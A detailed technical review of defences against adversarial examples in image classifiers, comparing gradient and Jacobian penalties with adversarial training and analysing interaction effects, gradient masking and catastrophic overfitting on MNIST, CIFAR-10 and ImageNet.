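| ReLU | 6.8% | 31.6% | 24.8 points |
| GELU | 30.0% | 32.6% | 2.6 points |
| SiLU | 30.6% | 33.4% | 2.8 points |

Since the two smooth activations gave almost the same result, smoothness seems to matter more than the exact shape. But the test used only one penalty strength, so it does not show that every penalty fails with ReLUs.

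The choice of activation function also affects adversarial training, though by less than two points here. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies such effects with AutoAttack so that gradient masking doesn't distort the comparison. A penalised GELU network should therefore be compared with an adversarially trained GELU network rather than an older ReLU baseline.

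### CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10, training a PreActResNet-18, a small convolutional network, for 300 epochs with each defence. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the penalised network had 39.6% robust accuracy and the adversarially trained one had 42.1%. They do not specify the network's activation function in their appendix.

The gap of 2.5 points is far smaller than Finlay and Oberman's 12.7. Gradient masking also does not seem to explain it, because going from 50-step PGD to AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy by about seven points for both networks.

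However, the adversarial training was weak. It used three attack steps but reached only 42.1%, below the 43.2% that AutoAttack measured for the single-step network from *Fast is better than free*. Better settings would probably have widened the gap. The comparison therefore shows only that a penalty can rival a modest version of adversarial training at the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

### Where the penalised network falls behind

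Adversarially trained networks have small gradients even though nobody penalised them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average ℓ1 norm of the input gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images, using publicly available networks:

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 57 |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37 |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 34 |

For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the gradient norm averaged 11 on images where ten-step PGD failed and 76 where it succeeded. Part of this difference comes from the loss, whose input gradient grows with the prediction error. Images the network already gets wrong tend to have large gradients, and they also count as successes for the attack.

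A small gradient does not guarantee robustness either. Ten-step PGD failed against the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on 0.25% of the images. The gradient norm on those images averaged only 0.03, but AutoAttack succeeded on all of them.

At clean images, the ℓ2 norm of the input gradient averaged 0.31 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin networks, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training, and their average curvature was also about the same. To compare the two networks away from clean images, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attacked 1,000 images with five-step PGD at 4/255 and measured the loss at points between each clean image and its attacked version. The penalised network had the lower loss very close to the clean image, but further along, its loss and gradient norm rose above those of the adversarially trained network. Its curvature jumped a short distance from the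 clean image.

They suggested that the penalised network may overfit to clean images. This agrees with the theory, in which a penalty at the clean image does not directly limit the linearisation error. Fine-tuning the penalised network for ten epochs on images with added Gaussian noise raised robust accuracy only from 51.7% to 52.0%. Adversarial directions are rare among random ones, so random noise seldom moves an image in a direction where the loss is steep.

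Properties of the gradient other than its size also affect robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a Swin-B so that its class-score gradients lined up with the edges in each image, without penalising their size. It reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 51.6% for the norm penalty.

### A regulariser without input derivatives

A newer method tries to get the benefits of a gradient penalty without computing an input gradient at all. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, start from the way a ReLU changes its input. If a layer's values before the ReLU are z, the change is

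$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)-z$$

which is zero for the units that are switched on and −z for those that are switched off. They pass c through all the later layers with the ReLUs removed. The result, φ, has one entry per class and shows how the layer's switching can affect the class scores. The regulariser adds γφ to the scores, with γ drawn at random between −1 and 1, and penalises any departure from the network's original prediction. It does this for every layer. Training needs extra forward computation but only the usual backward pass to the weights.

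Passing each layer's c back through the transposed weights also gives a direction in pixel space. To test whether these directions matter, Johnson and Rim attacked an undefended MNIST network with AutoAttack, then removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions for that image. The attack's success rate fell from 28.0% to 9.2%. Removing seven random directions, out of 784, lowered it only to 25.4%. Much of the perturbations' effect therefore came from directions determined by the network's switching pattern.

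Johnson and Rim then compared the regulariser with three-step and 40-step adversarial training on a small convolutional network. They use a relative budget, which is the ℓ2 length of the perturbation divided by that of the image. An average MNIST image has a length of about 9.2, so a relative budget of 0.02 is an ordinary ℓ2 budget of 0.18. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Relative ℓ2 budget | Undefended | Regulariser | 3-step training | 40-step training |
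|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.02 | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.05 | 95.47% | 97.50% | 97.93% | 98.10% |
| 0.10 | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.15 | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

Johnson and Rim regard the match at budgets up to 0.02 as their main result. But almost any reasonable defence would look equal at these budgets, because even the undefended network keeps at least 98.6% robust accuracy. The three defences differ there by at most 14 of the 10,000 test images.

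The larger ℓ2 budgets, from 0.05 to 0.15, are more informative. There, the regulariser achieves between 73% and 79% of the gain that 40-step training makes over the undefended network. This share stays fairly steady as the budget grows, but the absolute gap between the two defences widens because there is more to protect against. Under ℓ∞ attacks, which none of the networks had trained against, the share falls from 71% at a budget of 0.1 to 26% at 0.15. Johnson and Rim did not report results at the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, where they say neither kind of defended model keeps useful accuracy.

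Training with the regulariser takes 12.7 seconds per epoch, and 40-step training takes 8.7 times as long. The regulariser's time is equivalent to about 2.8 PGD steps, so three-step training is the fairer comparison, and it scores 4.3 points higher at a budget of 0.1 and 12.2 points higher at 0.15. Johnson and Rim selected their regularised network from 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy, and they say the small differences need replication with more seeds. They did not combine the regulariser with adversarial training.

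### How much room is left for a combination?

The penalty's shortfall measures how much adversarial training could add to it. The most a penalty could add to adversarial training is roughly the share of images that the adversarially trained network classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under one.

| Comparison | Test budget | Penalty's shortfall | Images adversarial training still loses to attacks |
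|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (Johnson and Rim) | relative ℓ2, 0.02 | 0.05 points | 0.4% |
| MNIST (Johnson and Rim) | relative ℓ2, 0.15 | 15.7 points | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (Finlay and Oberman) | 2/255 | 1.7 points | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (Finlay and Oberman) | 8/255 | 12.7 points | 29.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | 8/255 | 2.5 points | 27.8% |
| ImageNet (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | 1/255 | 0.4 points | 4.7% |
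| ImageNet (Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues) | 4/255 | 4.5 points | 21.1% |

At small budgets, there is little to gain from combining the defences. On MNIST at 0.02, even a perfect combination would add less than half a percentage point unless it also improved clean accuracy. A combination could gain much more at the usual CIFAR-10 and ImageNet budgets, where attacks still succeed on a fifth to a third of all images that adversarial training gets right when clean. Much larger budgets are also uninformative. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that perturbations near 64/255 distort images so heavily that classification becomes extremely difficult for both models it compares.

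Even if much greater robustness is possible, a penalty may not achieve it. Multi-step adversarial training had already made the Swin network's gradients at clean images as small as the penalty did. Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks were similar, with average gradient lengths of 0.40 after adversarial training at 8/255 and 0.35 with the ℓ2 penalty. A further penalty at clean images would thus mostly act on gradients that are already small, while the remaining failures occur farther from those images. Adversarial training, by contrast, provides the robustness at those distances that the penalised network lacks. A penalised network may therefore gain more from multi-step adversarial training than an adversarially trained network gains from the penalty.

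Single-step adversarial training leaves more room for the penalty to help. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B with FGSM from random starting points. Just before its robustness collapsed, this network was 0.8 points less robust than the penalised one. By epoch 57 it had 52% accuracy under FGSM but only 9.8% under 100-step PGD. This sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks is called catastrophic overfitting, and the penalised network showed no sign of it in 100 epochs.

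## What did the first experiments with both defences find?

Three research groups trained networks with both defences in 2017 and 2018. The combined networks were usually more robust than networks with one defence, but the results differ on whether the gains add up. On CIFAR-10, one group's combination gained more than twice as much as the two defences gained separately. In another group's experiment, adding the gradient-norm penalty to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by only about one percentage point. None of the groups trained on PGD examples, so the results only cover penalties combined with fairly weak adversarial training.

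### FGSM training with an input-gradient penalty

Ross and Doshi-Velez tried the combination on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers cropped from street photographs, with the images converted to greyscale. They trained a small convolutional network with FGSM adversarial examples at ε = 0.3 and a penalty on the squared ℓ2 norm of the input gradient.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the networks with FGSM at a range of perturbation sizes. The white-box tests used the gradients of the network being tested, while the transfer tests used adversarial examples made for another network. The network with both defences did best in the white-box tests and against examples made for an undefended network. They concluded that combining the defences increases robustness. They published the SVHN results only as a plot, so readers cannot calculate exactly how the defences interact.

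None of the networks, including the one with both defences, withstood adversarial examples made for the penalised network. The combined network did resist FGSM when the attack used that network's own gradients, and this combination of results is a common sign of gradient masking. Slight label leaking may also have raised its accuracy on FGSM examples.

A more innocent explanation for the failed transfer tests is that attacks on a penalised network may have to change what the image shows, which would fool any classifier. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this with 11 people, who saw adversarial examples without the original label and named the most plausible digit. For SVHN examples made for a penalised network, people chose the attacker's target 46.3% of the time, compared with 40.0% for an undefended network. On MNIST the figures were 16.4% and 2.0%. But these examples came from different attacks,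 which took many steps towards a chosen class, so the study doesn't show why the FGSM examples transferred so well.

### Do the defences work for different reasons?

Ross and Doshi-Velez argued that the defences combine well because they work for different reasons. To support this, they made FGSM examples at ε = 0.4 for three MNIST networks (undefended, adversarially trained and penalised) and recorded which examples fooled each network. Among the examples made for the adversarially trained network, those that fooled it overlapped relatively little with those that fooled the penalised network. They suggested that an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several networks, might therefore resist transfer attacks.

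This is weak evidence that the defences protect different images. The examples were made using the adversarially trained network's gradients, and an attacker targeting the penalised network could look for a different perturbation of the same image. Examples made for the penalised network fooled all three networks, so in that case the overlap was large. Two networks could also have different weaknesses even though a single network trained with both defences has the weaknesses of each.

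FGSM training hardly changed the size of the input gradients, while the gradient penalty made them much smaller and made them look more like the shapes in the image. But this difference may be due to the shortcomings of FGSM training, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues later found that multi-step training does shrink the gradients. The claim that the two defences work for different reasons therefore fits FGSM training at ε = 0.3 better than it fits adversarial training in general.

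The human study cannot settle the question either, because it included no adversarially trained network. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledged that a larger study would need one.

### Gains that more than add up

Jakubovitz and Giryes published all the numbers needed to calculate interactions. They measured robustness with DeepFool and reported the relative adversarial distance ρ, which is the average smallest perturbation found, divided by the size of the input. Their MNIST network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and their CIFAR-10 network had eight convolutional and two fully connected layers. They also used the CIFAR-10 network on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes.

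The table gives ρ as a percentage.

| Dataset and penalty | Neither | Adversarial training | Penalty | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Jacobian | 20.67 | 22.38 | 34.24 | 36.29 | +0.34 |
| MNIST, cross-Lipschitz | 20.67 | 22.38 | 29.03 | 32.38 | +1.64 |
| MNIST, input-gradient | 20.67 | 22.38 | 23.43 | 23.49 | −1.65 |
| CIFAR-10, Jacobian | 1.21 | 1.23 | 3.42 | 6.03 | +2.59 |
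| CIFAR-10, cross-Lipschitz | 1.21 | 1.23 | 2.08 | 4.04 | +1.94 |
| CIFAR-10, input-gradient | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.43 | 2.17 | +0.72 |
| CIFAR-100, Jacobian | 0.61 | 1.23 | 1.55 | 3.34 | +1.17 |
| CIFAR-100, input-gradient | 0.61 | 1.23 | 0.76 | 1.45 | +0.07 |

Combining the defences gives the largest distance in every row. On MNIST, the gains add up almost exactly with the Jacobian penalty but hardly at all with the input-gradient penalty, where adversarial training increases the penalised network's ρ by only 0.06. This fits the first-order theory, in which adversarial training overlaps more with an input-gradient penalty than with a Jacobian penalty. The ordering is the same on the CIFAR datasets, although all the interactions are positive there.

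The CIFAR-10 result is the strongest case for combining the defences, but it is strange. Adversarial training increased ρ by only 0.02 on its own, but by 2.61 when added to the Jacobian penalty.

The Jacobian penalty may have helped partly by making the adversarial training stronger. A DeepFool example lies just across the nearest decision boundary, so the size of the perturbation depends on the network. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation averaged 1.21% of the image's length for the undefended network and 3.42% for the one with the penalty. Jakubovitz and Giryes used DeepFool examples for training in at least one of their MNIST experiments. If they did the same on CIFAR-10, the penalty nearly tripled the perturbations used in adversarial training. In that case, larger perturbations of a fixed size might have strengthened the training without a penalty.

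When Jakubovitz and Giryes varied the penalty's strength, λ, on CIFAR-10, the penalty alone reached at most 4.83, well below the combination's 6.03. They did not try a comparable range of strengths for adversarial training alone.

The combination multiplied the undefended network's ρ by five, but later work suggests that better adversarial training alone could have matched that. On a different CIFAR-10 network, Finlay and Oberman found that multi-step adversarial training increased the average distance from 0.12 to 0.74, about a sixfold increase. The attacks also differed, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how little adversarial training achieved in the earlier experiment.

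The combined network's absolute robustness is also hard to determine, because ρ depends on how the pixels are scaled. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an average CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of about 29, so a ρ of 6.03% means a distance of about 1.7. That is more than twice the distance for Finlay and Oberman's adversarially trained network, which would suggest that DeepFool missed closer adversarial examples. If the pixel values are centred on zero, the length is about half as large and the distance is about 0.8, which is much more plausible.

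Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested with FGSM and with JSMA, an attack that changes the most influential pixels one at a time. Under FGSM, the Jacobian penalty beat the other single defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and adding adversarial training widened its lead. Under JSMA, the Jacobian penalty did best on CIFAR-10 but worse than the input-gradient penalty on MNIST. They suggested this was because a Frobenius norm suits ℓ2 attacks. Changing n pixels by an amount A gives a perturbation of length √n·|A|, so an ℓ2 defence mainly discourages large changes, whereas JSMA is designed only to keep n small.

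They did not run PGD, so their conclusion that the Jacobian penalty alone is generally better than adversarial training alone rests on weak attacks and weak adversarial training. In later comparisons that used PGD for both training and testing, adversarial training did better than input-gradient penalties at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget.

### How stable are the MNIST interactions?

An interaction of +0.34 looks like almost perfect addition, but other runs in the same study give quite different values. In one experiment, Jakubovitz and Giryes varied the share of DeepFool examples in each training batch, with and without the Jacobian penalty:

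| Share of perturbed examples | ρ without penalty | ρ with penalty | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.67 | 34.24 | |
| 10% | 23.73 | 35.57 | −1.73 |
| 20% | 22.29 | 37.14 | +1.28 |
| 30% | 20.71 | 34.32 | +0.04 |
| 40% | 19.53 | 34.43 | +1.33 |
| 50% | 18.74 | 36.89 | +4.58 |

Without the penalty, ρ is highest at a share of 10% and falls steadily at larger shares. With the penalty, ρ varies between 34.32 and 37.14 with no trend. The interaction is highest at a share of 50%, but this value exaggerates the benefit of combining the defences. Adversarial training at that share raises the penalised network's ρ by 2.65, and the other 1.93 points of the interaction arise because it lowers the ρ of the network without the penalty. When each method uses its best share, 10% without the penalty and 20% with it, the interaction is −0.16.

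The five combined scores have a standard deviation of 1.3. If this variation is random, noise in the combined network's score alone gives the interaction a standard error of at least 1.3, about four times the reported +0.34. The steady decline without the penalty suggests those runs were less noisy. But Jakubovitz and Giryes did not repeat any setting with new seeds, so the variation in the combined scores could be chance or a real effect of the share.

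Jakubovitz and Giryes say they reported adversarial training at the best share of perturbed examples in each case, but the best scores in this table, 23.73 and 37.14, are both higher than the headline scores of 22.38 and 36.29. The headline runs may have used different training examples, or the difference may be more noise.

The comparison between penalties is also inconsistent. The headline figure for the Jacobian penalty comes from a network trained normally first and with the penalty only in a second phase, while the figures for the other two penalties match networks trained with the penalty from the start. The Jacobian network trained with the penalty from the start had a ρ of 32.89 instead of 34.24, and using this value changes the interaction from +0.34 to +1.69. Using second-phase values for the other penalties lowers their interactions to +0.68 (cross-Lipschitz) and −2.25 (input-gradient).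 All three interactions keep their sign, but their sizes depend considerably on the training schedule.

In four more MNIST experiments, Jakubovitz and Giryes applied the Jacobian penalty to earlier layers. In some of these experiments, they fixed the weights after the penalised layer so that those weights could not change to compensate for the penalty.

| Penalised layer | Later weights | Neither | Adversarial training | Penalty | Both | Interaction |
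|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One before the last | Trained | 20.67 | 22.38 | 28.16 | 32.02 | +2.15 |
| One before the last | Fixed | 20.18 | 24.20 | 29.61 | 31.06 | −2.57 |
| Two before the last | Trained | 20.67 | 22.38 | 23.19 | 25.41 | +0.51 |
| Two before the last | Fixed | 17.60 | 20.83 | 22.52 | 24.21 | −1.54 |

The combination again beats both single defences every time, so the MNIST evidence that it increases DeepFool distances is fairly consistent. The evidence that the gains add up is much weaker, because the interaction ranges from −2.57 to +2.15 across these four experiments and is negative in both experiments with fixed weights.

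Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, reported variation between repeated runs. They gave three small MNIST networks FGSM training with and without a gradient penalty, then tested them with FGSM. At ε = 0.3, the results were:

| Network | FGSM training | FGSM training and penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 95.72% ± 0.19 | 97.60% ± 0.34 |
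| B (convolutional) | 98.67% ± 0.07 | 97.80% ± 1.11 |
| C (fully connected) | 95.52% ± 0.74 | 96.62% ± 0.51 |

The penalty helped two networks and hurt the third. At smaller budgets, the differences were mostly within the standard deviations. For network C at ε = 0.3, increasing λ from 10 to 50 raised accuracy to 97.25%, but at λ = 1,000 accuracy fell to 94.65%, below that of adversarial training alone. Some of these runs also trained for up to 150 epochs instead of 100, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement.

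To save time, Seck and colleagues penalised only the gradient of the sum of all the outputs in this experiment, rather than each class's gradient. If the outputs are class scores, a network can make this penalty zero by adding the same function of the pixels to every score, without changing any prediction. If they are probabilities, the penalty is always zero, because they sum to 1. The results are therefore better evidence of the noise in such comparisons than of the effect of a proper Jacobian penalty.

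### What happened to the Jacobian?

Jakubovitz and Giryes also measured how flat each MNIST network was. The table shows the average Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the original images and at images altered by DeepFool.

| Training | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.140 | 0.188 |
| Adversarial training | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.0315 | 0.0550 |
| Both | 0.0301 | 0.0545 |

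Adversarial training reduces the gradient norm at the altered images by 24% when used alone, but by only 1% when the network already has the penalty. By this measure, the defences are largely redundant, because the penalty already provides nearly all the reduction that adversarial training would.

A bound from the same study relates these norms to robustness. Suppose that the correct class has the highest score, z_c. To first order, the ℓ2 distance d to the nearest decision boundary satisfies

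$$d \ge \frac{\min_{k\ne c}\,(z_c-z_k)}{\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F}$$

The numerator is the gap in score between the correct class and the closest other class. The denominator limits how fast that gap can close as the image changes. Jakubovitz and Giryes derived this ratio from DeepFool's formula for the distance to a linearised boundary and the fact that the difference between two rows of J is never longer than √2 times the norm of J.

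The penalty cut the norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, which would have raised this bound by a factor of 4.4 if the score gaps had stayed the same. The measured ρ rose only by a factor of 1.7, so the penalty probably also narrowed the gaps, which would cancel part of the benefit. This is not certain, because the true distance can be well above the bound.

Adding adversarial training to the penalty reduced the norm at the original images by a further 4% and increased ρ by 6%. The two changes are about the same size, so slightly more flattening seems enough to explain the small MNIST gain. Jakubovitz and Giryes did not publish the norms for CIFAR-10, where the combination gained far more and the norms would have been more informative.

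### A penalty on the largest gradient

In their 2018 paper on Lipschitz regularisation of the loss, Finlay and colleagues combined single-step adversarial training with a penalty on the largest input gradient in each batch. In the first-order theory, single-step training acts as a penalty on the average gradient norm, so they expected a penalty on the maximum to protect images that a penalty on the average leaves vulnerable.

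Their main network was a ResNeXt-34, which they trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. For ℓ2 adversarial training, each perturbation was a single step of length 0.01 along the gradient. The penalty weight was λ = 0.1. They did not tune either value. An ℓ2 PGD attack gave these results:

| Training | Error at ℓ2 0.1 | Median ℓ2 distance | Largest gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53.98% | 0.09 | 85.2 |
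| Adversarial training | 13.54% | 0.30 | 32.1 |
| Penalty | 19.13% | 0.21 | 21.4 |
| Both | 12.52% | 0.31 | 14.1 |

The error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies under attack, and the median distance is the perturbation size at which half the images fail. The last column is the largest ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient on the test set. Adversarial training alone raises robust accuracy by 40.4 points, the penalty alone by 34.9 and the combination by 41.5. The interaction is −33.8 points, which means the combined gain is that much smaller than the sum of the two separate gains.

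Adding the penalty to adversarial training more than halves the largest gradient but reduces the error by only one point. A penalty on the maximum mainly affects the few images with unusually large gradients, whereas robust accuracy counts all images equally. In a related paper by Finlay, Calder and colleagues, the average gradient norm on the test set fell only from 0.59 to 0.55.

The adversarial training was also extremely mild. Its budget of 0.01 is a fiftieth of the usual ℓ2 budget, so the perturbed images are almost identical to the originals and the first-order equivalence should hold well. The related paper lists an apparently identical network, with the same clean error, robust error and distances, and describes it as having a penalty on the average gradient norm. The experiment therefore comes close to comparing a penalty on the average gradient norm with one on the largest, so it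 isn't surprising that their effects overlap.

The related paper also reports results for stronger settings. With the penalty weight still at 0.1, raising the training strength ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the median distance from 0.31 to 0.48 and cut the error at ℓ2 0.1 from 12.52% to 10.31%. Raising the penalty weight to 1 as well increased the median distance to 0.52 but raised the error slightly, to 10.95%. Strengthening the adversarial training made much more difference than adding the penalty had. But the paper includes no network with ε = 0.1 and no penalty, so one can't tell how much the penalty contributed at that strength.

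### Other networks and norms

Finlay and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other networks, and with FGSM training plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The table shows robust accuracy for perturbations of ℓ2 norm 0.1.

| Network and defences | Neither | Adversarial training | Penalty | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllCNN, ℓ2 | 61.9% | 82.9% | 70.7% | 83.1% | −8.6 |
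| ResNet-34, ℓ2 | 44.0% | 81.8% | 72.9% | 83.3% | −27.5 |
| ResNeXt-34, ℓ2 | 46.0% | 86.5% | 80.9% | 87.5% | −33.8 |
| AllCNN, FGSM and ℓ1 | 61.9% | 75.6% | 76.5% | 78.4% | −11.8 |
| ResNet-34, FGSM and ℓ1 | 44.0% | 69.7% | 75.3% | 77.5% | −23.4 |
| ResNeXt-34, FGSM and ℓ1 | 46.0% | 76.7% | 79.7% | 82.8% | −27.5 |

Combining the two defences gives the most robust model in each row. The penalty adds 0.2 to 1.5 points to ℓ2 adversarial training and 3 to 8 points to FGSM training. The gains for FGSM training are probably larger because FGSM is an ℓ∞ attack, while the test uses ℓ2. Switching from FGSM to ℓ2 adversarial training would have helped more than adding the penalty. On the ResNeXt-34, ℓ2 training alone reaches 86.5%, compared with 82.8% for FGSM training with a penalty.

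None of this carries over to larger perturbations. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the error of the ResNeXt-34 was 100% with no defence, 98.3% with ℓ2 adversarial training, 99.96% with the penalty and 98.1% with both. Even with the stronger settings in the related paper, the error was at least 91.6%, compared with 54.2% for the multi-step network of Mądry and colleagues. The combination is therefore not a useful defence at the budgets that later studies use, despite its positive result at ℓ2 0.1.

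### The effect of the tanh layer

Finlay and colleagues reported better results at 8/255, but only for networks with an extra layer just before the softmax. This layer normalises each class score and then applies

$$s \mapsto t\,\tanh(s/t)$$

where t is a number that the network learns. The function is nearly a straight line for small scores but levels off at t and −t, so it limits how large the scores can get. The table compares the ResNeXt-34 with and without this layer.

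| Training | Error at ℓ2 0.1, without / with | Error at ℓ∞ 8/255, without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53.98% / 23.97% | 100% / 73.33% |
| ℓ2 adversarial training | 13.54% / 12.71% | 98.34% / 62.44% |
| Penalty | 19.13% / 19.64% | 99.96% / 72.46% |
| Both | 12.52% / 12.12% | 98.10% / 63.82% |

At an ℓ2 perturbation size of 0.1, the layer changes the interaction from −33.8 to −3.7 points, but the combined network's error barely changes. Most of the change in the interaction comes from the network with neither defence, whose error drops by 30 points. That leaves less error for each defence to remove, so the sum of their separate gains falls from 75 points to 16.

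With the tanh layer, adding the penalty to adversarial training reduces the error at ℓ2 0.1 by 0.6 points but increases it by 1.4 points at ℓ∞ 8/255. It also reduces the median ℓ2 distance from 0.61 to 0.56. Adversarial training with the tanh layer and no penalty therefore has the best result at 8/255, 62.4%, although in the paper's text that figure is attributed to the combination.

The paper's headline improvement of 11 percentage points over earlier work, at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, also depends on the tanh layer and not on combining the two defences. The network with the layer and the penalty had an error of 78.42%, compared with 89.9% in earlier work. Adding adversarial training left the error almost unchanged, at 78.59%. Without the tanh layer, every version of the ResNeXt-34 had an error of at least 99.89% at that budget.

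The layer may give less real protection than the published results suggest. The tanh function always increases and is the same for every class, so it never changes which normalised score is highest. It can make a network more robust only by changing what the other layers learn. But it can also make the network harder to attack by shrinking the gradients that attacks use. When a score is three times t, the function's slope is only 0.01, so the gradient through that score shrinks a hundredfold. At five times t, it shrinks by a factor of more than 5,000. The published distances come from PGD, which can fail when gradients are this small, so the rise from 0% to 26.7% robust accuracy at 8/255 in an otherwise undefended network is suspicious. A loss such as DLR would not fully solve this problem, because it cancels a constant scaling of the scores but not the levelling off of the tanh function.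 Attacking the scores before the tanh function would be a better test.

### Why do the studies disagree?

Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Finlay and colleagues reported robust accuracy, which cannot exceed accuracy on clean images. Without the tanh layer, the ResNeXt-34 starts at 46.0% robust accuracy, and adding both separate gains would take it to 121.3%. The combined network classifies 95.9% of clean images correctly, so its interaction could not have been higher than −25.4 points. This ceiling therefore accounts for about three quarters of the reported −33.8 points.

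Distances have no such ceiling. The next table shows how much each defence increases the undefended network's distance in both studies. It uses the Jacobian penalty results from Jakubovitz and Giryes, and the results for ℓ2 defences on a ResNeXt-34 from Finlay and colleagues.

| Experiment | Adversarial training | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakubovitz and Giryes, MNIST | +8% | +66% | +76% |
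| Jakubovitz and Giryes, CIFAR-10 | +2% | +183% | +398% |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes, CIFAR-100 | +102% | +154% | +448% |
| Finlay and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | +233% | +133% | +244% |
| Finlay and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | +83% | +130% | +138% |

The disagreement remains, so the ceiling cannot fully explain it. Finlay and colleagues found the combination barely better than the stronger single defence. Jakubovitz and Giryes found that the combination's gain matched the sum of the two separate gains on MNIST and far exceeded it on the CIFAR datasets.

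The two defences were much more alike in the study by Finlay and colleagues. Their adversarial training used tiny perturbations, so it worked almost like an input-gradient penalty, and the penalty they added also acted on the gradient of the loss. In theory, a Jacobian penalty overlaps less with adversarial training. The experiments of Jakubovitz and Giryes are consistent with this, since their input-gradient penalty had a lower interaction than the Jacobian penalty on all three datasets.

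Weak adversarial training explains some of the large interaction on CIFAR-10 but not the one on CIFAR-100, where adversarial training alone multiplied the distance by 2.0. The penalty alone multiplied it by 2.5. These effects seem to multiply instead of add, since their product is 5.1, close to the 5.5 measured with both defences. DeepFool training could produce this pattern because its perturbations grow with the network's robustness. Finlay and colleagues used training perturbations of a fixed length, which a penalty could not enlarge.

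The attack and the kind of average may also matter. Jakubovitz and Giryes used the mean DeepFool distance, which a few images can raise considerably if DeepFool finds only very distant adversarial examples for them. Finlay and colleagues used PGD and the median, which such images hardly affect. If combining the defences made DeepFool less reliable, the interaction would look larger than it is. Running PGD on Jakubovitz and Giryes's networks would have tested this.

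Finally, the sign of the interaction can change with the test budget, even for the same networks. For Finlay and colleagues' ResNet-34 without the tanh layer, the interaction is −27.5 points at ℓ2 0.1. At ℓ∞ 8/255, robust accuracy is 0% with no defence, 0.9% with adversarial training alone, 0% with the penalty alone and 12.3% with both, which gives an interaction of +11.4 points. But the combined network's median ℓ∞ distance is about 2/255, almost the same as with adversarial training alone. Either the combination protects a minority of images unusually well, or PGD failed to find their adversarial examples.

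## Does a penalty still help modern adversarial training?

In single-step adversarial training, some penalties can prevent a sudden and almost complete loss of robustness. But the penalties designed for this purpose mainly act on changes in the input gradient between nearby images, rather than on its size. In the most informative test of multi-step training, a Jacobian penalty raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a percentage point, and some of the strongest recent methods don't use such a penalty.

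### Why single-step training collapses

Catastrophic overfitting, the collapse in robustness to multi-step attacks, can happen within an epoch or two. On CIFAR-10 it hardly affects clean accuracy and raises accuracy under FGSM, sometimes above clean accuracy. Anyone who monitors training with FGSM alone will think it is going well.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) attacked a collapsed network and a network trained on ten-step PGD, each at several budgets. Both were PreActResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10.

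| Test budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.2% | 0.2% | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 5/255 | 91.3% | 0.0% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| 9/255 | 58.1% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 45.9% |
| 13/255 | 49.3% | 0.1% | 40.7% | 30.3% |
| 17/255 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |

FGSM fools far more images at 3/255 than at 5/255, even though the larger budget also allows every smaller perturbation. FGSM always takes the full step, so at 5/255 it misses adversarial examples closer to the image. Teymourian and colleagues call this epsilon overfitting. If every training perturbation has the same size, the network can lower its loss at that distance and leave it high at smaller distances.

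A second-order approximation shows how this happens. Let p be the sign of the input gradient g, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Moving every pixel by α in the FGSM direction changes the loss to roughly

$$L(x+\alpha p) \approx L(x) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 - \tfrac12\,c\,\alpha^2, \qquad c = -p^{\top}Hp$$

If c is positive, the loss bends downwards along the step. It peaks at

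$$\alpha_{\text{peak}} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{c}$$

and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. Suppose that the peak is at 6/255 and FGSM takes a step of 8/255. FGSM overshoots a little but still achieves 89% of the possible increase in loss. If the peak moves in to 3/255, the same step lands where the loss is lower than at the clean image. The "adversarial" training image is then easier than the original, and training on it does nothing to remove the peak. PGD, with its smaller steps, can still find the peak.

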